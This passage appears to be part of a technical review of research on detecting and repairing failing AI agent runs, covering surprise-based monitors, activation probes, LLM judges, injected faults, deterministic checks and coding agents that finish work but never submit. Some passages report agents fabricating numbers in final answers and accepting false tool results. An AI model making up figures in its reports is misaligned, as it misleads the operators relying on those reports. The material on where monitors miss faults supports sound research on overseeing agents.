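With λ = 1, a task that the other model solved in 8 of 10 attempts starts at Beta(9, 3), which has a mean of 0.75. The policy draws a random success rate from each task's distribution, divides it by the average number of tokens an attempt at that task uses, and attempts the task with the highest result. On the Qwen runs, with a budget of 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks. A policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53, and one that used the true success rates solved 173.

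On 250 held-out tasks with Laguna, a policy that only stopped runs early, using the rebuilt monitor after five turns, solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues then replaced the monitor with artificial ones whose accuracy they could control. Stopping runs helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes to easy tasks, which leaves few failing runs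 to stop.

These thresholds apply to an operator who can choose among tasks and already has data on their difficulty and cost. A company that has to attempt every request may still want to save tokens while accepting a fixed loss of successes, which is the goal of the abort cascade. A less accurate monitor could be good enough for that.

### Interventions that break successful runs

An operator can try to correct a run instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure during a run. Its pooled AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the prompt.

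On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell from 57% to 55% at best. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the start of runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. With Qwen-3-8B, interventions triggered by the critic at its standard threshold led to 51% success, and equally frequent random interventions led to 49%, so accurate prediction made little difference.

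Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple balance. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention should help only if more than 82% of runs fail. The actual failure rate was 89%, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The full test on 202 tasks showed a gain of up to 2.8 points. The estimate of d is rough, however, because only about one run in ten succeeded in the pilot.

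Even perfect prediction would have limited value. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points but would require a second run.

The same balance explains why starting again from scratch barely helped in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. At a target false-positive rate of 25%, 58.8% of the runs that the monitor stopped would have failed. A fresh attempt solved 20.2% of these, but it also failed on 27.5% of the tasks where the stopped run would have succeeded. At those rates, restarting helps only if more than 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.202) = 57.7% of the stopped runs would have failed. The actual share was just above that, and the agent's overall success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. A fresh attempt shares only the task with the stopped run, yet it succeeded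 72.5% of the time when the stopped run would have succeeded and 20.2% of the time when it would have failed, so much of the difference between the two groups was task difficulty.

Letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits worked better. It recovered 28.9% of the failures and lost 8.8% of the successes, which lowered the break-even point to 23%. The success rate rose to 71.8%, and the agent used 43.8% more tokens than without intervention.

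## Injected faults and monitors that watch each step

Comparing attempts at the same task shows whether a monitor can distinguish failing runs from successful ones, but not what went wrong or at which step. A researcher who deliberately injects a fault knows both. Dubey injected faults into agents' runs and measured how many a monitor could detect from the log alone. The collection has 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, using three small open models and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. The faults include loops, cascades of tool errors, goal drift (the agent works on something other than its task) and corrupted content (a tool returns garbled or irrelevant text).

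### Predicting the next step of a healthy run

After each step, the monitor turns the log entry into a telemetry vector, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the text (as an embedding), the model's uncertainty about its tokens, the action it took, the length of its output and any error. Operators of commercial models often cannot get token probabilities, but when Dubey removed them, the monitor's AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places.

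Whether a step looks normal depends on the steps before it. A search may be routine at the start of a run and odd just before the final answer. Dubey therefore uses echo state networks, small recurrent networks that keep a running summary r of the run. In the standard form of such a network,

r_t = tanh(W r_{t−1} + V x_t)

predicted x_{t+1} = U r_t

where x_t is the telemetry vector at step t. The matrices W and V are random and stay fixed. Training fits only U, using healthy runs, so the monitor needs no examples of failure. The gap between the predicted and the actual vector is the step's surprise. A fault should raise it, because the network has learned only how healthy runs continue.

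### Adding up small surprises

One surprising step is weak evidence, since healthy runs contain some too. The monitor therefore adds up surprise over time with a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. If e_t is the surprise at step t, in standard deviations above its healthy average, then

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t − k)

The monitor keeps a sum for each channel, which is a group of telemetry features. At every step it subtracts the allowance k from each sum, so ordinary fluctuations cancel out, and it never lets a sum fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold.

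The following numbers are invented. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.

| Step | Surprise, text channel | Sum | Surprise, error channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The text channel triggers the alarm at step 5. None of its steps reaches two standard deviations above normal, so a rule applied to each step separately would need a very low threshold to catch this run.

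The drawback is that the alarm is delayed. A steady surprise of δ adds δ − k to the running total at each step, so an alarm takes about 3 / (δ − k) steps in this example, which is 3 steps for a surprise of 1.5 and 15 for 0.7. If the run ends sooner, the monitor misses the fault.

### Detection by type of fault

In the abstract, Dubey reports that the monitor detects 71% of failures within a 5% false-alarm budget, with an AUROC of 0.872. The paper attributes these figures to simulated telemetry, which a program wrote without any language model, so they mostly show that the monitor can recover patterns Dubey built into the simulator. The network's average AUROC over eight datasets was lower, at 0.802.

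Dubey compared the network with a memoryless detector that scores each step by its Mahalanobis distance from healthy steps. This is similar to Naagarajan and Streif's distance from successful runs, but it also accounts for which features normally rise and fall together. The network's advantage grew with the time the fault had to develop, from 0.09 when the run ended within three steps of the fault to 0.40 when it continued for nine or more. The memoryless detector's AUROC averaged 0.807 over the eight datasets, so memory did not improve ranking overall. An operator whose agents finish in a few steps could use the simpler detector.

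Detection also varied with the kind of fault. Depending on the dataset, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops but only 0% to 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. A loop changes what the agent does, but an agent that receives the wrong document reads and summarises it as usual. Dubey therefore added nine features that describe the content of tool results, such as whether a result shares any relevant words with the task. The monitor then caught 58% of content faults, such as wrong documents, up from 27%, and 79% of behavioural faults, such as loops, up from 74%. When alarms for both kinds of fault had to stay within a single limit on false alarms, it caught only 45% of content faults.

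The monitor also has to be calibrated to each agent's normal behavior. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen agent and used it on a Llama agent doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The released monitor also did poorly on the SWE-rebench coding runs, where *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.44 to 0.55 through the first thirty steps. It did better on two collections from other research groups, with AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.779 without retraining.

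An advantage of injecting faults over collecting natural failures is that the researcher decides which runs to break, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising hard tasks. But a run with a fault in it may still reach its goal, so a monitor that stops a run at every injected fault would also stop many that were going to end well. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into 24 multi-step tasks and compared the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run by the same model. When a tool had returned a false value, the two states matched in 60.4% of runs, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. The fault therefore made little measurable difference to the final state, although it could still have put a false value into the agent's report.

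### Where the judge and the monitor fail

Dubey also tested an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same kinds of faults. On 161 prompts built from labelled runs, the judge detected 54.8% of the faults (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the healthy cases (2% to 13%).

Detection rates differ sharply by type of fault, which these averages don't show. The judge recognised goal drift in all 21 cases but detected only 18% of context corruption. The monitor's results were roughly the reverse. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal on four of five datasets, but every monitor based on step-by-step surprise missed a slow drift, because each step differed only slightly from the last. A judge can compare the current step with the original request, however gradually the agent got there. The monitor's content features help most with corrupted content, although their 58%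 detection rate covers a wider set of faults and runs than the judge's 18%.

A combined system can run the fast monitor at every step and call the judge only when something looks suspicious. The monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time of a judge call. In a simulation, Dubey first assumed a judge that detects 90% of faults with a 2% false-alarm rate. The combined system then caught 82% of the faults that a judge checking every step would have caught, with 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured accuracy, the share fell to 43%. The judge's accuracy on each call matters more in the combined system because the judge has fewer chances to notice a fault.

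Other judges miss similar faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into teams of agents and asked five language models to list the three most likely faults in each trace. The models listed the right fault in 23 to 25 of 25 cases when a tool had returned an error, but in only 0 to 5 when the tool's output was corrupted. The traces showed only a short preview of each output, so some of the corruption may not have been visible. But when the models were also given a fault-free run of the same input, their recall on corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

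Loops were almost as hard for these judges. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, listed the right fault in 2 of 25 cases, and the best of the other models did so in 12. Yet every loop contained at least three identical calls, and the trace included a count of repeated calls. A few lines of code could have found every loop, but they might also have flagged harmless repetition.

Agents often miss false values too, so a judge can't rely on the agent to point them out. In Kraishan's experiments, the six models treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible false value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs without a fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably coincidental. Kraishan then told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they had expected, but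 their detection rate for false values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Models accept false tool results even when they could have answered without the tool. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents repeated a mildly corrupted search result in their final answer 68.0% of the time on average. On questions that the same models answered correctly without a search, the rate was still 56.4%. In such runs, an output-text monitor checks a fluent answer that agrees with the tool result.

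### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey's monitor did much worse on natural failures. Thirty runs at a high sampling temperature, which makes the agent's choices more random, produced 11 failures without injected faults. The agent stopped before finishing in seven, made up a count in three, and blended retrieved material into an unsupported answer in one.

The behavioural monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC over all 30 runs was 0.31 to 0.42, so they tended to give failures lower scores than successes. The higher temperature explains part of this, because the monitors had learned what was normal at a lower temperature. Even after recalibration at the higher temperature, they raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Dubey planned a larger replication with 55 runs, but it yielded only two possible fabrications, too few to test detection.

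Eleven failures are a small sample, but the result fits how the monitor works. When an agent stops early, there are no further steps in which surprise could accumulate. A made-up number can appear in an otherwise ordinary sentence after an ordinary sequence of calls. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had completed the task caught all seven early stops with no false alarms.

### Checks that recompute the answer

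Dubey extended this approach with other deterministic checks, which are programs that apply a fixed rule to the log and need no training. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received. If an agent looks up three items at $12, $15 and $20 but reports a total of $49, the check gets $47 and flags the run. A second check tests whether the agent made every call the task requires, and a third tests whether the tool could have returned a result in the form logged.

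The table compares the first two checks with the monitor on the same runs. Temperature 0.2 is the setting for normal use.

| | Total only | Total and required calls | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

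Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures at the lower temperature, so that comparison favours them. On 120 new runs, with the rules unchanged, the total check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms among 64 successful runs. Without adjustment, the checks also caught all 110 of a Llama agent's failures, with no false alarms in its 10 successful runs. Ten successes are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since a check with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still raise none in ten runs about 5% of the time.

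The check on the form of tool results is narrower but faster, because it can raise an alarm on a single plainly impossible result without waiting for a CUSUM to build up. It raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs, and it flagged 46% of runs with context corruption and 44% of runs with loops. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault.

These checks do well because the agent has to report a total that follows from its tool results, and the operator knows which calls the task requires. Neither is true of an open-ended research question. The checks would also pass a correct sum of false prices. Dubey's check for made-up numbers uses a less exact rule and catches less. It looks for a source for every amount of money in the agent's text, either in a tool result or in an arithmetic combination of tool results. It raised no false alarms on 9 healthy runs but caught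 only about half of 11 fabrications that Dubey had provoked.

### Rolling back and trying again

A check that names the problem can also help repair the run. For 55 failed runs, Dubey restored the conversation to a checkpoint and let the agent continue from there, with or without a new instruction. Without one, 16% of the runs succeeded by chance alone. When the prompt named the failed check, without giving any values, 45% succeeded.

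A general instruction to check the work again and a message containing the detailed finding each recovered 36%. Telling the agent to use its calculator recovered 28%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the message naming the failed check was significantly better than trying again, but Dubey did not show that it was better than the general instruction. The detailed finding contained the correct total in 26 of 55 cases but recovered no more than the general instruction, so the repairs did not depend on giving the agent the answer.

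Over all 120 runs, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. This is better than many of the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested, which lowered success by disrupting runs that were going well. Dubey's checks flagged no successful run, so repair fixed failures without disrupting runs that would have succeeded anyway.

Repairing runs after the behavioural monitor raised an alarm worked less well. In a test with five runs for each of five types of fault, retrying fixed only one type, goal drift, in four of its five runs. When the tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. The alarm did shorten looping runs, which ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

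### How a false tool reply changes the agent's next action

Exposing a plausible false value usually requires an outside source, but sometimes the earlier conversation already contains the true value. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested whether a false reply detectably changes the agent's own probabilities in such cases. In 53 retail tasks from tau2-bench, they replayed the correct actions up to a call that looks up an order. They then replaced the reply to that call and computed the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned to the reply and to the next action. Everything before the reply was identical, so any change in the probabilities was due to the reply.

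The replacement was one of three faults. The first was a failed call, in which an error message replaced the order. The second was a false order status, such as "delivered" for an order that was still pending. The third was a payment identifier that had the right format but did not belong to the customer.

The first measure is how unexpected the reply is. For a reply x of |x| tokens, the surprisal is

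S = −(1/|x|) log P(x | context)

Xu and colleagues compute it twice. S₀ uses only the tool's schema, which describes the form of a valid reply, and S₁ also uses the conversation so far. The gap is G = S₁ − S₀. If the tokens of a reply have a typical probability of 0.5 given only the schema and 0.8 given the conversation as well, then S₀ = 0.69, S₁ = 0.22 and G = −0.47. The gap was negative for all 53 true replies, because the conversation makes a true reply easier to predict. A false value that conflicts with the conversation should raise the gap.

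The second measure is the agent's probability distribution over its next action, which can be a call to any of 16 tools or a reply to the customer. The entropy of this distribution uses the same formula as tool entropy but describes a single choice the agent has not yet made. Its maximum is log 17 = 2.83. Xu and colleagues also recorded the most likely action and the total probability of tools that read the order again.

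The table counts the cases in which each measure changed compared with the true reply. The last column excludes cases in which the agent was already almost certain of its next action.

| Fault | S₀ rose | Gap rose | Most likely action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

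The failed call shows up in every column. An error message does not look like an order, so the schema alone makes it improbable. The failed call also changes behaviour sensibly. From the faulty reply onward, the most likely action changed at 28 points, and at 16 of them the new action was to read the data again, usually by repeating the failed call.

The false payment identifier usually raised the gap but did not change the agent's next action, because that action rarely depends on the payment method at this point in the task. The gap rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. The measure therefore responds to a conflict between two strings that are both in the context.

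The false order status reversed this pattern. It was the hardest fault to see in the reply and the most likely to cause a wrong change to a customer's order. The gap rose in about half of the cases, as expected by chance. The customer had either described the order's state in ordinary language or not mentioned it, so there was often no earlier value for the false status to contradict word for word. But the status determines what the agent may do under the shop's rules, since a customer can return a delivered order but not a pending one. The most likely action changed at 15 points after the false status. At 9 of these, the new action was one that alters the database, and at none was it to read the order again.

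The entropy of the next action was less informative than the action itself. Its median after a true reply was only 0.005, and any effect of a fault had almost disappeared by the following step. An agent can also be as certain about repeating a failed call as about making a wrong change, in which case the entropy is the same for both.

These measures are not yet a working monitor. Each result compares a false reply with the true reply at the same point, but an operator would not have the true reply, and Xu and colleagues report no alarm threshold or false-positive rate. They also forced the agent to follow the correct actions after the fault, so the experiment does not show how many tasks would have failed. For the payment identifier, a program that compares each new value with those already in the conversation might do as well without using probabilities. Xu and colleagues expect neither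 measure to detect a reply that misleads without contradicting anything, such as a plausible note about a return policy that no tool can confirm.

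## Coding agents that finish the work but never submit it

A wandering agent runs out of budget without submitting work that a probe classifies as finished. It fails even if its code is correct. Of 99 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro, 59 failed, and Vicentino counted 20 of those failures as wandering (34%, 95% interval 22% to 46%). A series of working papers from May and June 2026 used these runs to look for signs of wandering in text, activations and actions, and to find out what makes a wandering agent submit.

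### Why the probe misses these runs

The probe reads layer 43 of the model's 64 layers, just before each tool call. It compares the average activations of successful and failed runs and uses ten of the entries in which they differ most. A high score means success, unlike in most of the probes described so far. Vicentino published the details in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under the username caiovicentino. The moderators rejected the post under their rules on AI-written text and quality, so it has not had the scrutiny a forum discussion might have given it.

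The probe's AUROC was 0.934 in five-fold cross-validation, which scores each fifth of the runs with a probe trained on the rest. Vicentino used the probe's score to decide which failures count as wandering, so by definition the score stayed above 0.70 in all 20 wandering runs. Their median final score was 1.000. An operator who treats any score above 0.70 as a success would therefore miss all of them.

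A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss a third of the failures, but a high AUROC limits how often it can rank a failure above a success. The 59 failures and 40 successes form 2,360 pairs. If the AUROC covers all of these pairs, the probe ranked about 156 of them wrongly. Even if all 156 involved a wandering run, the probe would have ranked the wandering run below the success in about 80% of the 800 pairs that include one. Either the successes scored even closer to 1 than the wandering runs, and a stricter cut-off would catch some wandering runs, or the AUROC and the final scores come from different steps of the run.

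A follow-up, *The Lever Is Late* (2026), suggests why the score stays high. It applied the network's output stage to the residual stream at each layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped computing there. The judgement that the task is done was readable by layer 23, but the decision to call the finish tool appeared only in layers 51 to 63. At the points tested, the model gave that call a probability of 0.59 in successful runs and 0.07 in wandering ones. The probe at layer 43 therefore detects the judgement about the work before the model decides whether to submit.

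### Six detectors on the same runs

Vicentino tested six detectors for telling the wandering runs from the successes. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs.

| Detector | Signal | Wandering runs flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the run | Text | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Early warning from text | Text | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Repeated claims of completion | Text | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
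| Cross-layer disagreement | Activations | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Residual stability | Activations | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Tool-entropy collapse | Actions | 11 of 20 (55%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The text detectors raised few false alarms when applied to finished runs, and more when used to give warnings during a run. Residual stability, which checks whether activations have settled, detected almost nothing.

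Cross-layer disagreement compares activations at different layers. It had the highest recall but also flagged nearly a third of the successes. Vicentino suspects that the signal comes from layers 11 and 55, the outermost of the five recorded, but the tests could not separate this from the effect of using more layers. Vicentino also selected failed runs for their high scores at layer 43, which may inflate the result. A score can be high partly by chance, and other layers are unlikely to share the same chance error, so this selection makes disagreement between layers more likely.

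Combining detectors raised recall. Text after the run and tool entropy together flagged 14 of the 20 wandering runs and 2 of the 40 successes. Text and cross-layer disagreement together flagged 16 of the wandering runs and 12 of the successes, with a lead time of 15 turns.

### A loop in the tools but not in the words

Vicentino expected wandering agents to keep rechecking finished work. The detector for repeated claims looked for this by counting consecutive turns with phrases such as "tests pass" or "code is correct". It failed because successful agents repeated such phrases more persistently than wandering ones. The reported p-value of 0.92 appears to come from a one-sided test. If so, the evidence for a difference in the opposite direction is also weak (p = 0.08).

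The loop did appear in the tool calls. Wandering agents ran tests, viewed files and ran tests again, but described each check in new words. Their median tool entropy was 0.41 times that of the successful runs. A monitor that counts how often each tool is used can therefore detect a loop that a search for repeated phrases would miss.

The cut-offs suggest that agents in half of the wandering runs mostly used one tool rather than alternating between two. An agent that divides its calls evenly between testing and viewing has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The detector flagged half of the wandering runs at a cut-off of 0.45. To score that low, an agent must make at least 83% of its calls to a single tool if the cut-off is in nats, or 91% if it is in bits. If that tool was the command line, as it might be for an agent that both tests and views files there, the calls could have contained many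 different commands.

Some agents that do well also check their work repeatedly. nilenso's *Reference Tables* classify the steps of four models on 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks (44%). It also ran another check without editing anything since the last one 13.3 times per run, compared with 0.3 to 3.4 times for the other three models. A monitor that treated these checks as a sign of failure would therefore flag Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often.

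Agents also tend to keep checking after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. On SWE-bench Verified, the median successful run of Qwen3-Coder stopped 16 steps after its first correct patch. The median share of steps that came after that patch was 35% for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. In the settings where Cim and colleagues classified these later steps, agents spent 48% to 63% of them on verification and 15% to 29% on exploring the code. Some of this extra work is sensible, because the agent cannot see the hidden tests. Wandering looks like an extreme form of the same habit, so a detector has to distinguish agents that check for a long time from agents that never stop checking.

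### How much 60 runs can show

The false-positive rate of 5% is 2 of 40 successful runs. Its 95% interval is about 1% to 17%, and at 17% an operator who stopped every flagged agent would lose one success in six. The recall of 55% has an interval of 32% to 77%. The text detector that flagged no successes could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 9%. Vicentino acknowledges the small sample and warns about the harm false alarms could do at scale. A revised version of the paper dropped the word "breakthrough".

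The recall and false-positive figures are probably optimistic, because Vicentino appears to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 60 runs that produced the figures. They are also sensitive to the exact cut-off. At 0.45, the entropy detector caught 10 wandering runs and flagged 1 success. At 0.40, it caught only 5 and still flagged 1 success. A quarter of the wandering runs therefore lie between these two values, and a slight change in how an agent uses its tools could move them across the cut-off.

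The project also tried many other measures on these runs. In one of its earlier papers, *Explore-Consolidate Dynamics in Cross-Probe Coherence Separate Successful and Failed LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), it abandoned five candidate signals before settling on the correlation between several probes. That measure separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.677, and a control showed that its first version had largely reflected the length of the run. When researchers try many signals on one dataset, some will look good by chance. The entropy difference is too large to explain this way, since its p-value of 0.000001 would still be 0.0001 after correcting for 100 tests. This is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't confirm the exact recall.

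Part of the difference in entropy may come from the finish tool, which successful agents call and wandering agents don't. If the calculation includes that call, it raises the entropy of a successful run even if the agents otherwise behave alike. One finish call adds less than 0.1 nats to a calculation over 50 calls, but can add as much as 0.33 to one over only the last ten. A fair test would exclude the finish call.

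### Tool entropy as a late signal

After a run ends, a program can detect wandering by checking the log for a call to the finish tool. This check would find all 20 wandering runs without flagging any run that submitted, so an operator doesn't need any of these detectors for finished runs. Tool entropy is useful only if it falls early enough to save some of the budget or rescue the run.

The signal's AUROC was 0.888 when Vicentino measured it late in the run, but only 0.688 over the first ten turns. The LessWrong post recommends combining text and entropy to stop agents automatically, but gives the combination's lead time as "post-hoc", meaning that it works only after the run has ended.

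Entropy over a whole run falls slowly when an agent starts calling only one tool, because the early calls remain in the count. If an agent makes 40 calls spread evenly over four tools, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If it then calls only one of them, the entropy is 1.24 after 20 more calls and 0.94 after 60, and it takes about 250 to fall below 0.45. Counting only the last 20 calls would bring the entropy to zero after 20 calls to the same tool, but a successful agent that runs many tests before submitting would also score low.

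Activations did not give a clearly better early signal than behavior. *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), a pre-registered test on the same runs, measured how far the residual stream moves from one turn to the next. Wandering agents moved less in the early turns at all five layers, but none of the 20 combinations of measure and layer remained significant after correction for multiple tests. At layer 31, early movement had an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.688 for early tool entropy. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, early movement identified only 1 to 3 of the 20 wandering runs.

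The title overstates these results. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.170 to +0.211, so the activations could be considerably better or worse. The result gives an operator no reason to capture activations to detect wandering early, but it does not show that the two signals are equally good.

The probabilities of the agent's next tokens may give earlier warning. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that repeat identical or equivalent actions. They calculated action entropy from these probabilities rather than from counts of past calls, and found that it began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. Their monitor uses a rank test to compare a window of recent actions with actions from runs that never looped.

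Duan and colleagues also tried to prevent loops. Raising the sampling temperature when needed cut the share of looping runs from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT. Summarising the history cut it to 9.6% for Qwen and 24.5% for Klear. The early signal may not work for Vicentino's wandering agents, which may have varied their actions rather than repeating them as Duan's agents did.

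### Tests on other agents

Vicentino looked for the same drop in tool entropy in public collections of coding runs by Llama-70b and a GPT-5 router. A router passes each request to one of several models. The ratio in the table is the median entropy of wandering runs divided by the median entropy of successful runs.

| Agent | Wandering runs | Successes | Ratio | p-value | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
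| Qwen3.6-27B | 20 | 40 | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.89 |
| Llama-70b | 1,358 | 488 | 0.41 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | at least 0.62 |
| GPT-5 router | 137 | 664 | 0.71 | 8.9 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.83 |

A tiny p-value in a large sample can accompany a small difference, so the last column converts it into an AUROC. If the p-values come from a Mann-Whitney test, a standard comparison of ranks, then

AUROC = 0.5 + z × √[(m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)]

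where m and n are the sizes of the two groups and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the p-value. For Qwen, z is about 4.9 and the square root is 0.080, which gives 0.89. The published value is 0.888, so the assumption about the test seems right. For the GPT-5 router, the formula gives about 0.83, a good separation despite the weaker ratio. The bound for Llama is low only because Vicentino reports its p-value as an upper limit.

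These replications test a somewhat different claim. The public collections contain transcripts but no activations, so no probe could have identified runs in which the work seemed finished. "Wandering" must therefore have a broader meaning there. It covers 59% of the 2,315 Llama runs, against 20% of the Qwen runs, and probably includes many agents that ran out of budget before finishing the work. The results show that low tool entropy accompanies a failure to stop in three different models, but not that it identifies the failures a probe misses. The identical ratio of 0.41 for Qwen and Llama could easily be a coincidence, and Vicentino asks for independent replication before anyone treats it as a discovery.

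A fourth collection, of runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unsuitable. Its creators had selected the runs for training other models, and failed and successful runs followed the same sequence of tools, ending with a submission. The collection therefore cannot contain wandering and is not evidence about whether Claude wanders.

The tool entropy signal disappeared on MALT, a collection of agent runs from the evaluation organisation METR that covers more than 15 families of tasks. Median entropy was 1.459 for runs that reviewers had labelled as giving up and 1.449 for successes (p = 0.81). There was little reason to expect the same pattern, because an agent that gives up stops trying, whereas a wandering agent keeps going. Vicentino also points out that MALT agents have only a few tools, which limits how much entropy can vary. Tool entropy is a candidate signal for coding agents that have many tools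 and don't stop, but it has no support as a general sign of failure.

### Interrupting a wandering agent

A signal before the budget runs out could still be useful if the operator can act on it. *Modality Matters* (2026) returned to the 20 wandering runs and sent the agent one new user message at a point where its tool entropy had collapsed. With the message, 14 of the 20 runs (70%) ended in a submission, compared with 6 (30%) without it.

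The paired test gives p = 0.021, which is consistent with nine runs that submitted only with the message and one that submitted only without it. If the message had no effect, each of these ten runs would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021. The message therefore probably has an effect, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

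The content of the message didn't seem to matter, since a neutral message worked as well as one that asked the agent to make a new plan (p = 1.0). However, 20 runs are too few to detect a small difference. In the baseline, six of the 20 agents submitted on the repeat without any help, though all 20 had failed to submit the first time. So the task alone doesn't determine whether an agent wanders, and chance decides some of these runs.

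The first three attempts to steer the agent by changing its activations had no detectable effect, including one that added a vector to the residual stream at layer 11 (p = 0.63). *The Lever Is Late* then copied activations from successful runs into wandering ones at the late layers where the decision to finish appears. This produced a valid finish call at 5 of 12 decision points, compared with none of 12 without the change (one-sided p = 0.031). The effect was significant only when the activations came from a successful run of the same task. An operator who has such a run already has a solution, so the result helps explain wandering but offers no practical remedy.

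Sending a user message takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the experiment included only wandering runs. Vasudev and colleagues found that interventions can break runs that would have succeeded, and nobody has measured how often this message would do so. The message may be safer than undoing an action because its content is neutral, and an operator could send it near the end of the budget without a detector.

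Giving the agent an explicit way to stop can also help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked coding tasks in ways that only outside help could fix, such as making the source files read-only. Across eight frontier models, 33.5% of these runs exhausted their budget, although in almost all of them the agent had already found enough evidence that it was stuck. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human reduced budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7%. These agents had not finished the work, but like agents that finish and never submit, they had trouble using what they knew to decide to stop.

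### Was the probe wrong?

An agent can be labeled a "failure" either because its code is wrong or because it never submitted the code. Of the 20 wandering agents, 19 had produced a patch. If a patch was good, the probe classified the work correctly, and the agent failed only because it didn't submit the patch.

*Modality Matters* ran the benchmark's tests on the patches that the agents submitted after the interruption. The share of runs that solved the task rose from about 23% to 50% (p = 0.062). This suggests that the probe was right about many of the wandering runs but wrong about many others. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate sessions, and an agent could still have changed its code after the interruption. A more direct check would be to run the hidden tests on each patch at the step where the probe's score first passed 0.70, much as Cim and colleagues tested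 the code after every step.

The simplest remedy for the runs with a good patch is to have the harness collect and submit the current code when the budget runs out. Those runs would then succeed without any need to detect the failure. The harness would also submit the bad patches, but those runs had failed anyway.

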